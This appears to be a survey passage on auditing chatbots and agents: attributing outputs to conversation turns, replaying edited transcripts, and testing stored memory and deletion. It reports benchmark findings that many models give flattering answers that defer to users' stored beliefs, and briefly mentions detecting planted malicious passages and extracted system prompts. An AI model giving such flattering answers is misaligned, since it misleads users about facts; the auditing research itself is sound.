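The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a reward among players who earned it together. The auditor starts with only the final request, adds the earlier turns one by one in a random order, and records how much each addition changes $v$. The random order only determines when each turn is added, and the turns keep their original sequence in the conversation the auditor sends. A turn's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

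With the two allergy turns there are only two orders. Whichever turn enters first raises the probability of a nut-free dessert from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each turn therefore gets $(1 + 0)/2 = 1/2$. For $n$ turns, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\right].$$

The sum covers every set $R$ of turns that doesn't include $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those turns enter before $i$. The values add up to the difference between the full conversation and the bare request. If a nut-free dessert has a 30% chance with neither turn and a 90% chance with one or both, each turn gets 0.3, for a total of 0.6.

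Dana's two turns also get 1/2 each, because whichever enters second makes the whole difference.

| Method | Either turn is enough | Both turns are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one turn | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Test one turn alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The Shapley values are thus the same in both columns, even though a user who wants to remove the influence has to delete both turns in the first column but only one in the second. When an audit narrows to two or three turns, it is better to also report the probabilities for every combination.

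Testing every combination of turns takes too many requests for longer conversations, because 20 turns have 1,048,576 combinations. Auditors usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of random orders of the turns instead, which takes about $n$ requests per order for $n$ turns.

### What to put in the gap

Two earlier methods handle long numerical histories, where the auditor often can't leave a step out. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) studied a fraud detector that reads a sequence of bank account events, such as logins and transactions, and scores the risk that somebody has taken over the account. To "remove" an event, they replaced its values with averages from the training data.

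Grouping old events saves queries. The method splits the history into an older and a more recent part, calculates Shapley values for the two parts from four runs of the detector, and moves the split back in time until the older part's value falls below a threshold. The older part then counts as one event. If it contains 53 of 60 events, the number of combinations drops from $2^{60}$ to $2^8$, or 256.

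When the detector predicted fraud, the older part typically covered about 90% of the history. The latest event contributed 41% of the score on average, so analyzing that event alone would have missed much of what determined the score.

Grouping can hide an influence if two old events have large but opposite effects, because their combined value may be close to zero. Using averages is also a problem, because the average of a login and a payment is an event that no account has ever produced, and the detector's output for it may be unusual.

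Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, fill the gap with real data. One of their test cases was a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Their method, TIME, might replace several hours of one patient's heart rate with the same hours from another patient. It tests each series of measurements in up to three steps:

1. Swap the whole series between patients and check whether the model's errors increase.
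2. If they do, search for the shortest window that accounts for nearly all of the increase, and test that window.
3. If the window matters, shuffle the values inside it to test whether their order matters.

The p-value at each step is $(b+1)/(B+1)$, where $B$ is the number of altered data sets and $b$ is the number on which the model's average error was no larger than on the original. With 50 altered data sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Sood and Craven apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the tests at each branch of this hierarchy to try to keep the share of false discoveries at 10%.

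TIME measures errors, so it requires the correct answers, which chatbot auditors seldom have. It also counts a series as important only if the series makes the model more accurate. If a chatbot became ruder after informal messages but stayed just as accurate, TIME would not detect the dependence. An auditor could adapt TIME to measure changes in the outputs instead of errors.

In a chat transcript, the auditor can delete a turn or replace it with something else. Deleting "I'm allergic to nuts" compares the remark with no remark, while replacing it with "I can eat anything" compares it with contrary information and may well produce a larger difference in the output. An audit should therefore specify the replacement whenever it reports an effect.

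### Finding a few turns among hundreds

Wang and colleagues' method, TracLLM, also groups texts, but it does so repeatedly to find the $K$ texts that contributed most to an output:

1. Divide all the texts into slightly more than $K$ groups.
2. Estimate each group's Shapley value by adding whole groups in random orders.
3. Keep the $K$ groups with the highest values, split each of them in half, and return to step 2. Stop when every remaining group is a single text.

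With $e$ random orders, the number of requests grows in proportion to $K e \log n$, compared with $e n$ for ordinary sampled Shapley values. To find $K = 5$ texts among $n = 200$ with $e = 20$ orders, the auditor needs about 1,200 requests instead of 4,000.

In the test where leave-one-out found 13% of the malicious passages, TracLLM found 77%. Testing each passage alone also found 77%, and took about 4 seconds, compared with 404 for TracLLM. In another test, with false texts among 50 search results, TracLLM found 89% and testing each text alone found 87%. Most of the planted texts could cause the wrong answer by themselves, so these experiments are weak evidence that TracLLM can find texts that work only in combination. However, Wang and colleagues prove that it finds every responsible text if $K$ is large enough and the output appears either exactly when all of them are present or exactly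 when at least one is.

One of their refinements could mislead an auditor. They average only the largest changes that a text causes, for example the top 20%, instead of all of them. They made the models' answers deterministic, so the largest changes came from informative combinations of texts. If a service's answers vary at random, however, some of the largest changes will be due to chance, and even an irrelevant turn will get a positive score. The ordinary average is safer for such a service.

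Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, work with only 20 to 60 requests per answer. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which a gambler has to learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. Here each sentence is a machine, and the payout is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token of its original answer. Pan and colleagues assume that sentences contribute independently:

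$$V(S) = w_0 + \sum_{j \in S} w_j + \text{noise},$$

where $S$ is the set of sentences in the request. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the weights $w$. In each round, it draws one set of weights from this distribution, sends the sentences whose drawn weights are positive, and updates the distribution with the result. It therefore spends most of its requests on sentences that look useful.

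The test used 200 questions for which people had marked the supporting sentences. With 40 requests, the method's top-ranked sentence was a marked one 78% of the time, compared with 68% for SHAP, a standard approximation of Shapley values. On news summaries, the two methods performed about equally well.

The bandit can divide credit unfairly between turns that repeat each other. Suppose its early requests contain the allergy remark from turn 2 alone, then the remarks from both turn 2 and turn 9, then neither. The results fit a weight of 1 for turn 2 and 0 for turn 9. The algorithm will then rarely leave out turn 2, so it may never try turn 9 alone, which would also have been enough. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can settle on a poor solution. They also report that correlations between the estimated weights, but not the scores themselves, can reveal sentences that substitute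 for one another.

The bandit method needs token probabilities, and TracLLM uses them by default. The service must return the probability of text that the auditor supplies, not just of text it generates. For services that return only text, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing each new answer with the original by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and report that this version also works. Pan and colleagues leave the text-only case open.

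*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for text-only access. It uses 20,000 responses from the audited model to train a surrogate, a much smaller model that gives low "energy" scores to genuine pairs of prompts and responses and high scores to mismatched ones. A second small model then learns to select the prompt sentences that best fit a given response sentence. After training, the method needs no further requests to the audited model. LIME, a common method that fits a linear model to the results of random removals, needs up to 1,000 requests per prompt. At that maximum, it reaches 20,000 requests after 20 prompts.

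To check the selections, Rezaee and colleagues asked the audited model to write biographies from lists of facts. They gave it only the selected facts in one run and only the remaining facts in another, and scored how well each new text supported an original sentence on a scale from 0 to 1. The score with the selected facts was higher by 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.228 for Gemma-2-9B. A text-only version of LIME did slightly better, with differences of 0.131 and 0.250, while randomly selected facts scored lower than the remaining facts.

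For an audit, the surrogate has the same weakness as the scoring model in semantic transfer entropy. It estimates which sentences usually go together, without changing anything in the conversation under investigation. Rezaee and colleagues call the approach observational, not causal. It could still help an auditor with thousands of conversations choose which turns to remove in real replays.

| Method | Requests per answer | What the service must return |
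|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | Text or token probabilities |
| Sampled Shapley values | About $e n$ | Text or token probabilities |
| TracLLM | Proportional to $K e \log n$ | Token probabilities; text with BLEU |
| Bandit | 20 to 60 | Token probabilities |
| Energy-based surrogate | None, after 20,000 for training | Text |

### When a reply repeats the remark

Suppose a user tells a chatbot "I'm allergic to nuts," the chatbot replies "Noted, no nuts," and the user later asks for a dessert recipe. If the auditor deletes only the user's remark, the recipe may still be nut-free because the chatbot's reply remains in the transcript. This replay measures the remark's direct effect on the recipe, since the turns in between stay the same. To measure the total effect, the auditor deletes the remark and has the system regenerate all its later replies.

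The two effects can differ greatly. Suppose 95% of desserts are nut-free when the remark is present, 92% when the auditor deletes the remark but keeps the reply, and 40% when the system regenerates its replies without seeing the remark. The direct effect is 3 percentage points and the total effect is 55. A user who deletes only the remark can therefore expect little change in the next answer.

To measure the remark's total effect, the auditor should have the system rewrite its replies both with and without the remark in the conversation. If the auditor instead compares rewritten conversations without the remark to the recorded conversation that contains it, the difference will also include any effect of the rewriting.

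The user's later messages can also refer to content that was removed or replaced. For example, "Thanks for remembering the nuts!" reveals the allergy and makes no sense after a rewritten reply that never mentions nuts. The auditor can cut such messages or have a language model play the user, but with a simulated user, the estimated effect includes that user's reactions.

### Tracing a claim through several turns

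*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) shows how single-step attribution can stop too early. In its example, an airline's AI agent tells a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single-step method gives the highest score to turn 27, which only confirms that the booking has been cancelled. The claim goes back to turn 24, where the agent decided that the customer was eligible. The agent based that decision on the customer's health reason in turn 23 and an insurance record in turn 9, which it had found using the customer's ID from turn 3.

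Tokengeist follows such chains backwards:

1. Score every earlier sentence for its influence on the claim, and give each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence.
2. Select the three turns with the highest scores.
3. Stop at any turn that the user or developer wrote. At an assistant turn, start again from step 1 with that turn as the text to explain. At a result from a tool, such as a database, go to the assistant turn that requested it and continue from there.

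By default, it goes back at most eight steps. It then removes every link that scores less than 85% of the highest link score from the same turn.

Tang and colleagues tested this approach on 3,970 claims from 685 conversations. On TauBench customer-service conversations, their two best single-step methods found 18% of the original sources on average, and adding the backward steps raised this to 87%. Part of such a gain comes from searching more widely. When they scored sentences only by similarity of meaning, the backward steps raised the share of sources found from 40% to 77%, but the accuracy score for individual links was 15 out of 100, compared with mostly 40 to 63 for the best methods.

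Tokengeist needs only the transcript from the audited system, but its best versions score the sentences using the attention weights of an open model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced the TauBench conversations, so there the method traces what helps another model account for GPT-4.1's words. The trace might look the same if GPT-4.1 had ignored turn 9 and guessed the refund rule. The reference answers don't show whether it did, because language models produced them too, and Tang and colleagues say these answers don't represent the model's internal causes.

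A trace is therefore most useful as a list of inputs that may have affected the output. After finding turns 3, 9 and 23, an auditor with access to the agent can change the insurance record in turn 9, let the agent continue from there, and see whether it still promises a refund.

Tang and colleagues also had two open models rewrite every assistant turn, so that each model traced text it had written. They kept only the claims whose whole chain of sources was still present after the rewriting. On TauBench, this left 398 claims with one model and 319 with the other, compared with 3,099 in the main test. An auditor who uses the original system for the rewriting would probably lose fewer claims, but a long conversation can still change so much that the original claim never comes up.

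### Facts that the model already knows

Removing a text doesn't remove the same knowledge from the model's weights. If a manual in the conversation explains a programming command that the model learned in training, the model may give the same answer without the manual, so the manual will score near zero.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by teaching three open models the content of cybersecurity documents through further training. They asked questions with six passages attached, three from those documents and three from others not used in this training, and compared how four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33, so at the low end the rankings before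 and after training were almost unrelated.

Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to predict whether each passage's content came from the training documents. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content in training.

They call such scores unfaithful, but a low score can be a correct measure of causal dependence, because with these weights, removing the passage wouldn't have changed the answer. A low score doesn't show that the passage had nothing to do with the subject. The weights act like a second allergy remark that the auditor can't delete. Shapley values don't solve this problem, because they share credit only among the parts that the auditor can remove.

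In a query audit, the auditor can avoid the problem by using invented facts. A model can't have learned in training that the user's neighbour is called Oswin Tarrabeck, so if the name appears in a later answer, it almost certainly came from the conversation.

### Swapping in another conversation's message

Deleting a message removes its content, but also makes the conversation shorter and changes its rhythm. To separate these effects, an auditor can replace the message with one of similar length from another conversation. In the allergy example, the replacement might be "I'm moving house in May." The effect of deletion then splits into two parts:

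$$v_{\text{original}} - v_{\text{deleted}} = (v_{\text{swapped}} - v_{\text{deleted}}) + (v_{\text{original}} - v_{\text{swapped}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of having some message there, and the second is the effect of this particular content. If the chance of a nut-free dessert is 95% with the original message, 45% with the swapped one and 40% with none, the presence of a message alone accounts for only 5 of the 55 percentage points.

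Zhang and Emu (2027), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested AI agents that work together by replacing their messages with messages about a different problem. One or more agents work on a problem and pass a message to another, which gives the final answer. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, these mismatched messages lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 6.17 percentage points compared with no message. The original messages lowered it by only 1.00 point, so the correct content raised accuracy by 5.17 points. An auditor who had only deleted the messages would have seen just the 1.00-point difference and concluded that they hardly mattered.

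On harder mathematics problems, messages raised the same model's accuracy by 15.00 points. Messages about a different problem still raised it by 8.33 points, more than half as much. For the larger Qwen3-8B, messages raised accuracy by 10.00 points, and those about a different problem raised it by 8.13.

Zhang and Emu also replaced the message with one that the receiving agent had produced itself using the same amount of computation. On the school problems, Qwen3-4B scored 2.00 points lower with the other agent's message than with its own, although this difference could be due to chance. So even when a message's content helps the receiving agent, a second agent may not have been needed to produce it.

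Each experiment used only 40 to 100 problems, and many of the estimates are uncertain. Zhang and Emu treat an effect as negligible only if its whole confidence interval lies within one point of zero. None of the content or second-agent effects on the two mathematics tests met that standard.

The agents exchanged internal numerical states instead of text, so swapping their messages required access to the models' internals. When agents exchange text, an auditor can make the same swaps in an ordinary replay.

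### Noise in replays

Detecting small effects takes many replays. If deleting a turn lowers the chance of a nut-free dessert from 90% to 80%, the auditor needs about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. Testing every turn of a 20-turn conversation this way takes 4,200 requests, including the baseline. Because this involves 20 tests, the auditor should correct for multiple testing or confirm the most suspicious turns with new runs.

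Token probabilities greatly reduce this noise, because one request gives the probability of a particular answer. But that probability is only for one exact wording. Suppose the system originally suggested a pavlova. Deleting a remark about meringue from the history could make that answer much less likely and a sorbet more likely, without changing the chance that the suggested dessert contains nuts. To measure that chance, an auditor has to generate new answers and check which desserts contain nuts.

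### Implausible transcripts

An edited transcript may be unlike anything the system normally receives. If an edit removes the user's mention of nuts but keeps the assistant's reply, "Noted, no nuts", the model might respond to the mismatch with a question about that reply. Replacing a turn with one from another user can create an equally odd transcript. Computing Shapley values makes the problem worse because most of the combinations tested leave out many turns at once, which can produce a series of answers without questions.

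As a precaution, testers can edit the same part of the history in several ways, for example by deleting it, replacing it with a neutral sentence, or replacing it with another user's turn. If all three edits change the answer in the same way, the removed content is a more likely cause than the awkwardness of any one edit. Regenerating the later replies also makes the transcript more coherent, but the test then measures the total effect of the edit, including its effect through those replies, instead of the direct effect alone.

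### Replays on a later version

A replay tests the current system, which may differ from the one that produced the original output. Suppose a user who had mentioned an allergy received a dangerous recipe in March, and the company replaced the model before the replay in October. If deleting the allergy remark makes no difference in the replay, the March model's output may still have depended on it. The new model's output may also depend on the remark even if the March model's did not.

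Rerunning the unedited conversation is a useful first check. If the March answer never appears in 200 runs, replays can't be used to explain it. If it does appear, an explanation based on the replays is more plausible but not certain, since two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Auditors should therefore record the model version and run their replays soon after the original answer, preferably on a version that the service keeps fixed. Some services change a model without changing its name, and detecting this requires separate tests.

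The transcript must also contain everything that affected the answer. Hidden instructions from the developer and notes in stored memory may be missing from it, and those notes may have changed since March. If they are missing, an auditor who pastes the March conversation into a new account replays only part of the original input history, even if the model is the same.

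## Testing what stored memory does across sessions

An auditor who replays a transcript can edit only what appears in it, and it usually doesn't include the system's stored notes. To test how those notes affect outputs, the auditor can change them through the product's ordinary functions, or call the underlying model directly and supply different notes.

### How a remark reaches a later prompt

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the loop that mem0, a memory framework for AI agents, shares with similar systems:

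1. When new messages arrive, the framework finds related memories and gives them to a language model together with the messages.
2. The model writes new memories, such as "Alice moved to Lyon", updates older ones or summarises the session.
3. When a later request comes in, the framework selects the memories whose embeddings are most similar to it and inserts them into the prompt.

In the system's two equations, $g$ represents writing memories and $f$ represents selecting and reinserting them. The model writes new memories partly from old ones, and most of the stored text is in the model's own words. In one run, it wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns.

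Large commercial assistants may skip the selection. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites system prompts that users have extracted from such products. These prompts suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually insert a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation.

An outside tester can influence what a system writes to memory by choosing what to say, but can't dictate it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found an explicit request behind only 84 of 2,050 real ChatGPT memory entries, and in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) ChatGPT made 95% of 7,051 memory updates unprompted. The system may store a remark as a note, include it as a phrase in a summary or not store it.

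A product's visible memory may not include everything it can disclose about a user. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested five commercial products with 83 personal attributes. The visible memory contained 40% of them in ChatGPT, 39% in Replika and 25% in Claude. Gemini and Copilot showed no stored memories, but when asked a general question about the user, Gemini disclosed 14 of the attributes and Copilot disclosed 15.

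Outside testers can influence which memories are selected only through the wording of their question. They can control reinsertion only by turning memory off, unless they call the model directly and write the memories into the prompt themselves. Doing so gives them full control over what is inserted, but it doesn't test how the product writes and selects memories.

### Keep, remove or swap

The basic test is to ask the same question with the user's memory kept, with it removed, and with another user's memory in its place. As with swapped messages in a replay, the third condition separates the effect of what this user's memory contains from the effect of having any memory.

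Memory complicates the noise baseline, because chance affects the writing as well as the answer. Suppose a chatbot makes a note of "I'm vegetarian" in 80% of the accounts that mention it, and that a plan is meatless 95% of the time with the note and 30% without. Over many accounts, the chance of a meatless plan after the remark is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.82.$$

An auditor who builds one account and asks the question twenty times will find a rate near 95% or near 30%, depending on whether that account happened to get the note. The baseline should therefore come from asking the question once in each of several accounts with identical histories.

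Most products don't let an auditor copy a memory between accounts, so for the swap, the auditor has to build a second set of accounts with a different history of similar length. The removed condition is worth testing with both a memory-off account and a new one. If their answers differ, the first account's history still affects its answers with memory off.

### Memory that changes an action without guiding it

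If swapping a system's memory changes its output, the output depends on the memory, but the system may still use it badly. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) distinguishes dependence on memory from good use of it in an audit of robot policies, which are models that choose a robot's movements from camera images, an instruction and a record of earlier events. In a task called Put Back, the robot takes a block from a tray and must later return it to the same tray. By then both candidate trays are empty, so the camera image doesn't show which one the block came from.

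The audit works as follows:

1. Create two histories from the task's normal movements, with the block starting on a different tray in each, and let the policy form its own memory of each history.
2. Bring both histories to the same present, and check that every input except the memory is identical, including images, joint positions and clocks.
3. Run the policy once with each memory, using the same random seed, and save the two actions, $A_0$ and $A_1$.
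4. Score both actions twice, once as if the block had come from tray 0 and once as if it had come from tray 1.

The average distance between $A_0$ and $A_1$ gives the policy's sensitivity to memory. To find out whether the memory guides the choice, Zhang and colleagues average

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[Y_0(A_0) + Y_1(A_1)\right],$$

where $Y_0$ is +1 for a movement towards tray 0, −1 for one towards tray 1, and 0 if the direction is unclear, and $Y_1$ is the reverse. A policy that always heads for the same tray scores zero, even if the two memories make it take slightly different paths.

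They applied this to Mem-0, a published policy, on Put Back and on Swap, where the robot exchanges two identical-looking blocks using three trays.

| | Put Back | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Average change in the action | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correct choices | 72.9% | 50% |
| Average choice score | 0.529 | 0 |
| Pairs correct every time | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

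In every Swap pair, the robot chose the same tray with both memories, even though its action changed slightly more in Swap than in Put Back. The size of the change in the action is therefore a poor guide to how much memory matters. Success rates are also a poor guide, because Mem-0 completed 20 of 20 ordinary Put Back runs and 19 of 20 Swap runs, and a robot can make a wrong move, replan and still finish the task.

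In Put Back, "every time" means in all six decisions, one for each combination of the two memories and three random seeds. If each decision had independently had a 72.9% chance of being correct, only about 10 of the 64 pairs would have passed. Twenty passed because the errors were concentrated at one tray position, where the policy was right 11.5% of the time, compared with at least 86.5% at the other three.

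Zhang and colleagues also swapped memories during ordinary Put Back runs, both in Mem-0 and in a second policy, BridgeVLA++. When they reinserted the robot's own history, the two policies succeeded in 47 and 48 of 48 runs. With a history from the opposite tray, both failed every time and went to the tray in the inserted history. This is much stronger evidence that memory steers behaviour. The effect may not show immediately, so an auditor who scores only the next output can miss it. In one set of runs, the first movements after an early swap were all ambiguous, but the robot later went to the remembered tray in every run.

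The shared random seed mattered too. On a physical robot, changing the seed moved the joints by 0.0674 radians on average, while swapping the memory moved them by only 0.0076. Without a shared seed, detecting the memory's effect would take many repetitions.

The researchers had the policies' files and could replace the memory directly, so anyone with the same files can repeat the audit. An outsider testing a sealed commercial robot could give it two different histories that end in the same scene, but couldn't fix the random seed or check the robot's internal clocks.

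The same scoring works for chatbots. Suppose one account mentions a nut allergy and another a shellfish allergy, and the auditor asks both for a dinner menu. If the menus differ, that may be no more than a change of cuisine. The auditor should score each menu $A$ for both allergies and compute

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[V_0(A_0) - V_0(A_1) + V_1(A_1) - V_1(A_0)\right],$$

where $V_0$ is the share of menus without nuts and $V_1$ the share without shellfish. If 98% of the first account's menus and 70% of the second's contain no nuts, and 97% of the second's and 85% of the first's contain no shellfish, the result is 0.20. A chatbot that avoided both ingredients for everybody would score zero, however safe its menus were.

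### Memories that distort answers

An AI system should often ignore a stored memory. *PersistBench* tests this with 200 requests to which the memories are irrelevant, 200 factual questions on which the memories record the user's belief, and 100 requests that need a memory. In one of the requests with irrelevant memories, a user with a recorded fear of deep water asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration.

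Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models an average of ten memories per request and had another language model score the answers. In tests for inappropriate memory use and for deference to the user's beliefs, a model failed if at least one of its three answers showed the problem. In tests of whether it used relevant memories, a model failed if its single answer missed one.

| Model | Leak into unrelated subject | Flattering answer | Useful memory missed |
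|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 33.5% | 94% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 38% | 98.5% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 83.5% | 11% |
| GLM-4.7 | 47% | 99% | 21% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 49.5% | 97% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.5% | 99.5% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59% | 96% | 59% |
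| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.5% | 96.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Kimi K2 (0905) | 61.5% | 99.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76% | 99.5% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 99% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91% | 100% | 12% |

Newer models have since replaced most of these. The figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made other models fail. They also counted the worst of three answers, which raises the rates. With one answer per question, GPT-5.2 gave a flattering answer 36% of the time instead of 59%.

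The scoring is fairly subjective. Some users might appreciate a warning before a film about deep water, for example. Human raters agreed with one another only moderately. In a check of 52 answers, the scoring model flagged 25 for leakage, and a human annotator found no leakage in 8 of those.

Two controls show how much the memories contributed. When the models were given memories from another test case, their flattery rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%, and their leakage rates fell from 4–59.5% to 2–20%. The swapped runs used a sample of 50 questions, while the original rates seem to come from the full set (59.5% isn't possible with 50 questions), but that difference can't explain such a large drop in flattery. With no memories, five models still gave flattering answers to about 30% of the questions on average. Some of this is ordinary agreeableness, but the scoring model was given the stored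 beliefs even when the answering model wasn't, so it may have scored coincidental agreement as deference.

Stricter selection of memories reduced both problems but made the models much less likely to use relevant memories. When the researchers inserted only memories whose embeddings closely matched the question, leakage fell from 50% to 0% and flattery from 88% to 14%, averaged over five models. Failures to use a relevant memory rose from 20% to 97%.

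Many of the models are commercial, but the researchers put the memories in the prompt as text, so any outsider who can call a model directly can repeat the test. To test a product's own memory, an outsider would first have to enter the same facts through test accounts, and the product might store only some of them.

### What many conversations leave behind

In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) check whether a system has stored what it needs. They created 50 simulated users with 31 hidden traits each, such as a preference for blunt feedback or an experience that still affects the user's decisions. For each trait, the user asked for help with a task that might naturally bring the trait up, and a separate check removed tasks whose wording gave it away. After the last task, a language model tried to reconstruct all 1,550 traits from the memory, and another scored each attempt from 0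 to 1. The first model used the whole store in one version of the test and only the five records the system retrieved in the other.

| Memory | Tasks completed | Score, whole store | Score, five records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0 | – |
| Full transcripts | 99.9% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The store of a fifth system, Mem-T, was too long for the reconstructing model to read in full. With five records, it scored 0.47.

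Task completion doesn't test memory, because the system without memory did just as well. Comparing the last two columns distinguishes failures to store information from failures to select the right records. Of the traits that had come up in conversation, 66% could be reconstructed well from Mem0's whole store and 48% from the five records it retrieved.

Preferences about how the assistant should help were the easiest to reconstruct from five records, with scores of about 0.72 to 0.74. Past events scored between 0.23 and 0.35. Ma and colleagues explain that a system has to store an event together with its consequences. It may also be easier to guess that someone wants clear, practical answers than that they once missed a loan payment. Reconstructing one user's traits from another user's memory would show how much of the score comes from guessing.

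A high score shows only that a memory is available, which doesn't mean it affects answers. In a follow-up test, the researchers gave a model the five retrieved records and had it answer as the user. Its answers averaged 3.7 to 3.8 out of 5 on three measures of how well they fitted the user, compared with 3.4 without memory.

The researchers could read every memory store, and an outsider can repeat the study with the same published systems. With a commercial product, an auditor can run the tasks from test accounts and then ask questions that depend on the hidden traits. If the product fails, the auditor can't tell whether it never stored the trait, didn't retrieve it, or retrieved it but didn't use it.

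### When an answer returns as evidence

If a system stores its own answers, an early error can come back later as several apparently separate pieces of evidence. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, tested this with 190 questions in four memory frameworks. They planted an old claim, the answer to a different question, and compared three histories:

- The system stores the claim once.
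- It also retrieves the claim six times, without writing anything.
- It retrieves the claim six times and stores a derived record each time.

All three histories then received the same verified correction, followed by 30 queries that wrote nothing and a final question.

The researchers measured how prominent the old claim was among the retrieved records:

$$ED = \frac{\sum_r w_r b_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r}, \qquad w_r = \frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}.$$

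Here $r$ is a record's rank, $b_r$ is 1 if the record descends from the old claim and 0 otherwise, and $s_r$ is its similarity to that claim. If the system retrieves five records and the top three are exact copies of the claim, $ED$ is 0.72.

Retrieval alone had no effect. Before the correction, $ED$ averaged about 0.39 whether the system had only stored the claim or had retrieved it six times, and 0.93 when it had also written records derived from the claim. With DeepSeek V4 Flash writing the answers, the old claim never appeared in an answer unless the system had written derived records. When it had, the old claim appeared in 20% to 23% of answers, and accuracy fell from 98% to between 64% and 68%. The store contained the correction in those cases, but it also contained six records derived from the old claim.

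After the correction, $ED$ was 0.66 at the first query and 0.65 at the thirtieth in three of the frameworks. The queries wrote nothing to the store, so there was little reason for $ED$ to change.

The experiment also fixed the number of derived records at six, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't estimate how often such claims arise in natural use. It shows what happens once a system has made the copies, but not how many a system would make on its own, which probably depends on the framework.

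The researchers had access to the frameworks and could turn writing to memory on and off. An outside auditor can't stop a commercial product from writing to memory, but can vary how often a false detail is repeated. In some accounts, the auditor would state a false detail once, such as the wrong model of bicycle. In others, the auditor would also ask six questions that make the assistant repeat it. The auditor would then give the same correction in every account and compare how often the false detail reappears in each group.

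### Testing a deletion

The same copying makes memories hard to delete. In an example from *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a user tells an agent a private code and later deletes the message, but the agent has already written a summary that repeats the code. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, finds that existing forgetting methods typically edit one copy of a record and leave its derived copies in place. *Forget the Lineage* reports, from a reading of the source code, that mem0 version 2.2.1 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

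A change in an assistant's answers is weak evidence that a fact has been deleted from its memory. *MemCut* (2026) deleted the messages that disclosed 456 facts. The assistants' success rate on questions about those facts fell by 12 to 50 percentage points, but 85% to 99% of the facts could still be recovered from the remaining records. Only 1.8% of the evidence for these facts was in the same session as the disclosure.

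A better test compares the edited memory with one that never contained the information. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, did this with Gemma 3, an open model. As Gemma reads a conversation, it computes and stores vectors for each piece of text, which it uses for later replies. Ramesh modified the model so that a deletion request excludes all the vectors belonging to one exchange. But the model computed the vectors for later messages with that exchange in view, so they may retain some of its influence. Ramesh therefore also ran the model again on the conversation without the exchange. A perfect deletion would satisfy

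$$f(q; D_j(B(R))) = f(q; B(R_{\setminus j}))$$

for every question $q$, where $B(R)$ is the memory built from the history $R$, $D_j$ deletes exchange $j$ from that memory, and $R_{\setminus j}$ is the history without it.

In one case, a user's mortgage pre-approval rose from \$350,000 to \$400,000, and Ramesh deleted the update. Both the edited and the rebuilt memory then gave \$350,000, while a model that was only told to forget the update still gave \$400,000. Over 96 histories, the deleted answer appeared 15 times with the edited memory, 13 times with the rebuilt one, and 54 times with the instruction to forget. Without the rebuilt memory for comparison, all 15 would have looked like failed deletions. The answer also appeared with the rebuilt memory because the model may know or guess it, or other messages may support it.

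The difference between 15 and 13 is too uncertain to show whether any influence remains. Answer probabilities are a more sensitive measure. In an earlier test with 16 histories, the deleted answer was about a sixth as likely after editing as after rebuilding (1.75 nats lower). A suspiciously low probability can itself reveal that someone deleted something. For each of 16 other records, a statistical attack could do better than chance at distinguishing an edited memory from one that had never held the record.

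Ramesh's rebuild rereads the later messages unchanged, so a reply that repeats the deleted fact would restore it. In these tests, the later messages came from other sources and weren't responses to the deleted exchange. To remove that influence in a real conversation, the auditor has to regenerate the later replies too. Regenerating them measures the total effect of the deleted exchange, not just the direct one.

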